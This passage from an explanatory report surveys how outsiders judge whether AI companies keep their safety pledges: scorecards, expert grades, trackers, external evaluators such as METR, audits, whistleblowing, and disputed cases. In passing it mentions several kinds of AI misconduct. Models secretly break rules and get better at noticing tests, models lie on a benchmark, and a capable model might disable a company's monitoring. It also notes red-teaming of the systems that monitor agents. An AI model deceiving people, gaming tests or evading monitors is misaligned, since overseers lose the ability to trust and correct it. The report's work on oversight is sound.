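The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. About half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would already agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. If two people who studied the commitments closely disagreed about a quarter of the time, a company and its critics will probably disagree at least as often.

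These scores are now out of date. Microsoft, for instance, got no point for outside red-teaming, but by 2026 it reported working with many outside specialists. No one seems to have rescored the same 16 companies with the same checklist, although doing so would be fairly easy because the researchers published a justification for every score.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that puts public pressure on AI companies, applied a similar method to the Seoul commitments of 2024. It rated sixteen signatories and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the commitments. This result is also out of date, since Meta and xAI have now published safety frameworks, but Mistral still didn't have one in June 2026.

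### Asking experts for grades

A checklist can show whether a company published a safety test, but not whether the test was any good. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition of the index in July 2026.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts volunteered to review the evidence, and each graded the domains closest to their own field. They graded companies against absolute standards instead of comparing them with each other. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains.

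| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
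| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which means being prepared for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control. The Future of Life Institute writes on the index's web page that no company scored above a C- in this domain. That is true, but the highest grade in the full report is lower still, a D+.

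Small differences in score can produce different letter grades. The grades appear to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, from December 2025. Between the two editions, the institute added one expert to the panel and two indicators to the domain on current harms, covering major safety incidents and military use. The drop from C+ to C is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

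The experts' comments are often more useful than the grades because they identify specific gaps. The experts found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel considered. Such a trial compares how much harm people could do with access to a model and how much others could do without it. They also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests. Outsiders can use these findings even if they disagree with the grades.

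#### The retreat from pause pledges

According to the panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts particularly object to conditions that depend on competitors.

The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which openly replaced its promise. For OpenAI, the panel pointed to the clause about competitors. That clause weakens the company's promise, but OpenAI must still halt development at the Critical level. The grades don't reflect OpenAI's pause over Astra, which came two months after the panel received its evidence.

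Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have spoken in favour of being able to slow or pause AI development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they all attached heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none of the companies promised to go first. A company can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone, so these statements don't contradict the weaker pledges. But outsiders learn very little from knowing that a company supports a pause unless they also know its conditions.

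#### How far to trust the grades

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so one expert could base a grade mostly on test results and another on a single serious incident. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Leaving the weights open lets experts respond to what matters most at each company, but it makes the grades hard to reproduce. By contrast, anyone can look up why Wang and colleagues gave Adobe a zero.

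The experts also depended largely on what companies chose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about good ones. It tried to reduce this problem with a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. In one answer, OpenAI made the unflattering disclosure that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of a model.

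Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises a different concern. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share that worry. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for things the institute already wants them to do, namely answering its survey and endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If the experts gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall score. The experts' general outlook probably matters more, especially for existential safety, where people disagree about how likely a disaster is.

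Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, such as those about monitoring, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

Comparisons with Chinese companies are also difficult because these companies make fewer voluntary promises. This is partly because they take more of their direction from government rules and technical standards. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this, and the experts thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected that regulation.

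Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in both studies. Among these four, Google ranked third and Meta last both times. But both studies reward companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if one had inspected the companies from the inside. The scores also differ greatly. OpenAI scored 83% on the checklist but got a C from the panel, mainly because the checklist recorded whether certain documents existed, while the panel judged whether the company's safety practices were adequate.

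Other outsiders look only at safety frameworks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, rates how well each framework identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings, but its own panel decides the grades. SaferAI's ratings, last updated in July 2026, are based on what companies have written down, so a company could score well with an excellent framework that it didn't follow. METR's comparison doesn't rank the companies.

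### Tracking changes and breaches

A scorecard describes a company on one date, so a rating that comes out every six months could easily miss breaches that are visible for only a few days. Some breaches are this brief, such as when a company releases a model shortly before publishing the safety tests it promised.

The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and what it considers violations of them. The project relies mostly on careful reading. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases in which the project compared the exact wording of a safety framework with what the company did when it released a model. The evidence includes system cards, benchmark scores and release dates. The project sometimes also questions companies directly. For example, it asked Google whether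 an updated model had gone through new risk tests.

Gallagher sorts the failures into three groups, which need different kinds of evidence.

- **Evading the rules.** The company interprets its own wording so that a requirement doesn't apply. The Midas Project made this charge about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the project's interpretation wrong, while also calling its own wording "ambiguous".
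- **Ignoring the rules.** The company misses a clear deadline or exceeds a published limit. For example, xAI published its full safety framework six months after the deadline it had set for itself.
- **Changing the rules.** The company rewrites a requirement that has become inconvenient, as the project says Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

A missed deadline is the easiest violation to prove, because nobody needs to interpret a date. An accusation of evasion depends on what the pledge's words mean, and no independent body can settle that before the company releases the model. Watchtower entries that allege evasion are therefore best read as arguments and checked against the text of the pledge.

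Changing a rule is not a breach if the company reserved the right to change it. Gallagher still considers Anthropic's case the most important, because current laws don't stop a company from weakening its policy. It seems better to record changes separately from violations. Otherwise a company that openly replaces a rule would look the same as one that secretly breaks it, and companies would have less reason to be open.

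Watchtower can't show how often companies keep their promises, because it collects only failures. If it lists five violations by one company and two by another, the first may be less careful, or it may have made more promises, worded them more precisely or released more models. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same 30 questions about every company, including those with nothing to report.

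Tracking changes also requires someone to keep the old versions. METR's *Published company policies* does this for safety frameworks, and lists every version of Anthropic's policy since 2023 with the month of each. Open Terms Archive similarly tracks technology companies' terms and privacy policies. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, used a year of the archive's records to show that large companies were collecting more data to train AI, a trend made up of updates that might each have seemed minor on their own.

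Projects that track companies' safety practices depend on a few people to maintain them. One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, built AI Lab Watch to compare those practices, and according to the Future of Life Institute, it was last updated in September 2025. Anyone using a tracker should check when it was last updated before concluding that nothing has happened since.

### How to check a pledge yourself

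Anyone can combine these methods to check a single pledge. For example, the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment have agreed to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

Outsiders can keep their own copy of a pledge, save another in a public web archive, and note the date and version number. They can also look for related documents, since a company may state the same promise more strictly in one place than in another. Anthropic, for example, has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate, thinner framework that it wrote to comply with California's law. The auditor promise also comes from two texts, the September accord and the December announcement.

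Outsiders can split a pledge into observable acts, each described with one verb, and write down what would count as doing each act before they look for evidence. Otherwise, it is easy to lower the standard after finding something that almost meets it.

| Part of the auditor promise | Evidence that would settle it | What an outsider might still not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company engages an auditor | The company or the auditor confirms the arrangement and names the other | How much the auditor will be able to see |
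| It does so by 31 December 2026 | A dated announcement or the date of the contract | When the auditor will start work |
| The auditor is independent | A statement of any ownership links and other business between them | Informal ties, or hopes of future work |
| The auditor assesses whether the safety controls work | A published scope, followed by a summary of the findings | What the company left out of the scope |

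Outsiders looking for evidence that a company has kept a pledge can start with its system cards, transparency reports and safety framework. Some companies make this easier than others. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about each. Outsiders can then look for sources that the company doesn't control, such as the auditor's own website or a government filing. The evidence also has to concern the right model and period, because a company that tested its previous model thoroughly may not have tested the new one.

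Companies' claims to have kept a promise need the same scrutiny. Meta cited its public releases as proof that it shared information about risks, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

**Outsiders can ask the company directly**, which works more often than one might expect. When a journalist from MIT Technology Review asked the first seven White House signatories in 2024 how they had kept their commitments, six replied. A private individual may have less success, but a precise question such as "Which firm did you engage, and on what date?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Are you complying with the accord?" It helps to request a document as well as an assurance, and to save the reply, because the company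 may later contradict it.

**Record what you can't know.** A simple yes or no would hide most of what you have learned, so it helps to use a few more categories:

- *Kept*: a document or a visible act shows that the company did what it promised.
- *Not kept*: the evidence shows that it didn't, or a deadline for publishing something has passed and nothing has appeared.
- *Disputed*: the company and its critics agree on the facts but interpret the promise differently.
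- *No public evidence*: you searched and asked, but found nothing either way.
- *Not checkable*: no outsider could tell, whatever the company did.

Ideally, a second person would judge the same evidence without seeing your answers. Any disagreement is worth recording too, because the wording of the pledge may be the problem.

If by mid-January one of the six companies hasn't named an auditor or replied to your question, the correct entry is "no public evidence", with the dates you searched and asked, because the company agreed to engage an auditor but not necessarily to announce it. If the company replies that it is still negotiating with a firm, the entry becomes "not kept", even if it signs the contract a week later. If it names a firm in which it owns a large stake, the entry for independence is probably "disputed".

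## What can auditors and insiders see that the public cannot?

Checking pledges against public documents often leads to a finding of "no public evidence", because companies keep the relevant test logs, meeting notes and security records private. Outside evaluators with special access can read some of this material, and employees can read more. How much the public learns from evaluators depends on what the company shows them and what it lets them publish.

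### Three kinds of outside check

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs.

| Job | Question it answers | Access it needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model itself, preferably with its reasoning visible, and enough time | Whether the company acts on the results |
| Reviewing a risk report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | The unredacted report, the data behind it and answers from staff | Evidence that the company never mentioned |
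| Auditing compliance | Did the company follow its own rules? | Internal records, interviews and security systems, over a longer period | Whether the rules were strict enough |

Only a compliance audit is an external audit in the strict sense. Most of the published work so far has been testing and reviewing.

Even testing can depend heavily on what the company provides. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days but ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

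Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use them, has tested models for several developers. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The rate of this behaviour in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the models also became better at noticing tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies give this access voluntarily. It wants tests that are harder to game, because AI agents choose their own strategies and are difficult to predict.

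Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI in October, with a similar result. A framework that promises "monitoring" could be accurate without mentioning weaknesses like these.

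### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case of outside review. In them, the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The misalignment section of the August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

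METR first reviewed one of these reports in a 2025 pilot. It read drafts with and without redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic acknowledged that the work had also sped up some changes in its practices.

The May 2026 review shows more clearly what an outsider can change. It covered the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. After considering more internal evidence, including monitoring results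 and details of a staff survey, METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to amend the public report to match.

The reviewer objected, the company supplied more evidence, and the public document was due to improve. Outside review succeeded in strengthening the argument about the models, but this isn't evidence that the models became any safer.

By the autumn METR had much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

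METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis produced values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

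Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company says in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions.

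In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

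The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not easily have reached the second conclusion.

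### Who may publish?

A reviewer who finds a problem must also be able to tell people about it. METR's terms varied a lot in 2026, even with the same company.

| Work by METR | What the company could do to the text |
| --- | --- |
| Risk report on four companies, February to March | Withdraw partway through, or redact and anonymise its own non-public information |
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Edit METR's draft, which METR then had to approve |
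| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October | Veto the whole review or redact any part of it |
| Review and assessment of automated research, November | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They describe their review as fairly lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Even when a company doesn't use its veto, a reviewer may soften a sentence to avoid an argument. Readers also never hear about reviews that a company blocks completely.

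METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, had a similar problem. It says that the companies had some interesting supporting details removed, and that METR flagged redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

The November terms were better because METR could tell readers that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it. When Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October, the French technology site Clubic reported that six evaluators would be able to publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

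### Who pays, and who picks the auditor?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's requirements for evaluators, which include expertise in testing frontier models and independence. To count as independent, an evaluator cannot own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR is funded by donations, and in August it reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's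 *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

That is at least $200 million a year each, which is a lot for an evaluator but less than 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture as a whole would survive losing the contract. Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work, is much smaller and might find it harder to deliver bad news. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

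Funding evaluators through donations doesn't guarantee their independence either. In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter urging companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of these organisations share board members, former industry staff and funding connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

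Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally have to step aside from auditing it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

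The last point seems the strongest. METR's November findings were less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own public report, which is at least some evidence that METR hasn't held back out of friendship. But a company that can choose its evaluator, set the terms and end the arrangement has a lot of influence over an evaluator that wants to be invited back. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over outside reviews helps a little, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance. Each company also engages its own auditor under the Joint Commitment.

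A week after Anthropic's October announcement, the law professor Evelyn Aswad asked in Just Security whether the company's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations: Some Inconvenient Questions*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to her publicly. Its October post had already argued that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so trusted outsiders should see it and publish reasoned conclusions.

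Companies have a security reason to choose those outsiders carefully, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a legitimate reason to limit access, but companies can also use it as an excuse.

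### What happens after a bad finding?

When outside evaluators find a significant risk in a frontier model, the company usually does nothing in response that the public can see. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings about frontier models and classed 179 as significant risks. They then checked whether the company had publicly linked a specific and proportionate response to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

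They found none in 154 of the 179 cases (86%). Governments did little more. In a larger set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one of those involved binding action.

The study probably understates how often companies respond. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the flaw, and the study would count either as no response. The missing responses still matter because an outsider who reads about a dangerous flaw can't tell whether it still exists. A company could remove much of this uncertainty by answering each serious finding in writing, even if only to disagree.

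No evaluator in the arrangements described here can stop a release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Banks already have to fix problems that their supervisors find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

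### Why passing an audit may mean little

Suppose one company promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model, and another promises that its filters will block 95% of dangerous requests in an outside test. An auditor finds minutes of a meeting where the first company considered safeguards and added none, so that company passes. The second company fails because its filters block only 90% of the requests, although its model may be much safer than the first company's.

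Gallagher sees this problem in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the thinner of its two frameworks. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, in her view because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to leave details out of a legal text, but the omissions also give the auditor less to check.

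*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors, proposes standards for the audits themselves. It defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

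Readers could use these levels to judge how far to trust an auditor's answer, but a high level wouldn't guarantee that the auditor had asked a demanding question. If a company's framework is vague, a top-level audit could establish with great confidence that the company kept its promise, even though the promise required almost nothing.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, as Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. AVERI supported the bill and has piloted secure access for auditors. On AVERI's website, Carly Tryens complains that such laws require security and privacy during audits but offer little guidance on how to achieve them.

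### The proposed standards body

One answer to weak standards is to have someone other than the companies write them. In the United States, a private nonprofit writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to companies, and a federal regulator supervises it. Gallagher would like a similar arrangement for AI, with technical experts drafting the standards and the government overseeing them.

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is the brokerage industry's own body, and under federal supervision it writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which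 began before that month's alarm about AI safety.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous outside assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. If one shared body ran the same tests on every model, customers could at least compare the scores, and developers would find it harder to choose a lenient evaluator.

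FINRA can punish its members because brokers generally need to belong to it and a federal agency stands behind it. An AI testing body without such backing would depend on the companies it tested. For this reason, a Fortune article (2026) arguing for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, favours oversight from outside the industry. The bill, which OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. In September, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. Competitors would be motivated to find faults, but few companies would want to give them an unreleased model.

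The arrangements that followed do not include the body. The December timetable for the Joint Commitment sets no date for a common tester or standard.

### What employees can add

Unlike evaluators, employees can see how a company treats its promises without being invited in. They may know that a team rushed a test, or that a manager ignored its result, long before an evaluator arrives, but it is hard for them to tell anyone.

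In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Nothing in OpenAI's public safety documents indicated this. The company replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not enforce it.

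The disclosure changed how outsiders should interpret any earlier silence from former employees about broken safety promises. Those employees might have had nothing to report, or speaking might have cost them most of their savings. A ban on criticism makes it less likely that anyone will catch a company breaking its word, which also makes its other pledges less informative.

In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Outsiders can read these policies but can't easily tell whether employees trust them. A lack of complaints could mean that employees have no concerns or that they are afraid to raise them.

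Insiders who speak with the company's approval can also reveal pressures that a reviewer could not learn about from benchmark scores. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, later described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous abilities, because finding such abilities could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

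California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and may not retaliate against those who use it or go to the authorities. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had quietly dropped a pledge might have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which often protect reports of lawbreaking but not of broken pledges.

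## What happened when keeping a pledge became costly?

A pledge is hardest to keep when it would block or delay a release, a contract or a training run. Nine cases between 2023 and 2026 show what companies did in that situation. They are a selection, and most became public because something had gone wrong, while other pledges were kept or broken without being reported. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies keep their pledges.

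### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing a model rated High in cybersecurity outside the company. It also promised safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. The second promise addresses the risk that a model that is good at hacking and works inside the company could disable the monitoring there, even if no customer ever misuses it.

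On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level.

The company introduced safeguards against misuse, and testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of them. It had much less protection against misalignment. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

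OpenAI said in a note that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy, but it had no robust test for it and relied on substitute measures.

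The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

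OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, which uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in a column that describes the risk. But the next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. The framework also gives examples of arguments OpenAI can use to show it is safe from a misaligned model, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI could have made that argument in a safeguards report, which seems a better reading of the framework than treating it as a reason not to need the safeguards at all.

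It is still unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed the model lacked it, but nobody outside the company could check this, and OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy well. The company promised to state explicitly what it meant in a later version of the framework. Six months later, when it had to deal with Astra, the 2025 text still applied.

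### Google's update to Deep Think

Google's framework required new risk evaluations when an updated model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

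The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and said they showed the release was safe.

The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

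A gain of 53 percentage points looks like a material increase in performance, even though solving puzzles is not dangerous in itself. However, Google's quoted promise was to evaluate the model, and the company says it did. Nobody outside Google knows whether those evaluations covered everything the framework required. The inference about the new model is plausible but rests largely on the timing. This account of the exchange also comes from the group that made the accusation.

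### xAI's limit on lying

xAI set a limit that was much easier to check. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they otherwise treat as false.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. She replies that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous as a coding agent, because it can act as well as talk. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit.

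The scores are undisputed, but there is disagreement about which models the limit covered. Coding models arguably should be treated differently, since their users mostly want working software and can test it. But xAI would have been more convincing if it had written the exception into its framework the week before. The later result isn't very reassuring either, because a model can lie in almost half of the test cases and still meet the limit.

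### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. Researchers inside an AI company compete for computing power, so this was an unusually concrete promise.

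The pledge to that team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

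Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he restated the promise as one to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The restated promise is easier to meet because it could count product safety work that OpenAI would have to do anyway.

The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that outsiders could use to check either version of the promise. The 20% that it reported devoting to monitoring in August 2026 doesn't show whether it kept either one, since that figure was a share of the work being monitored.

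The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still devote the promised amount. But the team that was supposed to use it no longer exists, and the people who worked with that team say its requests for the resources were refused.

### Google's ban on weapons

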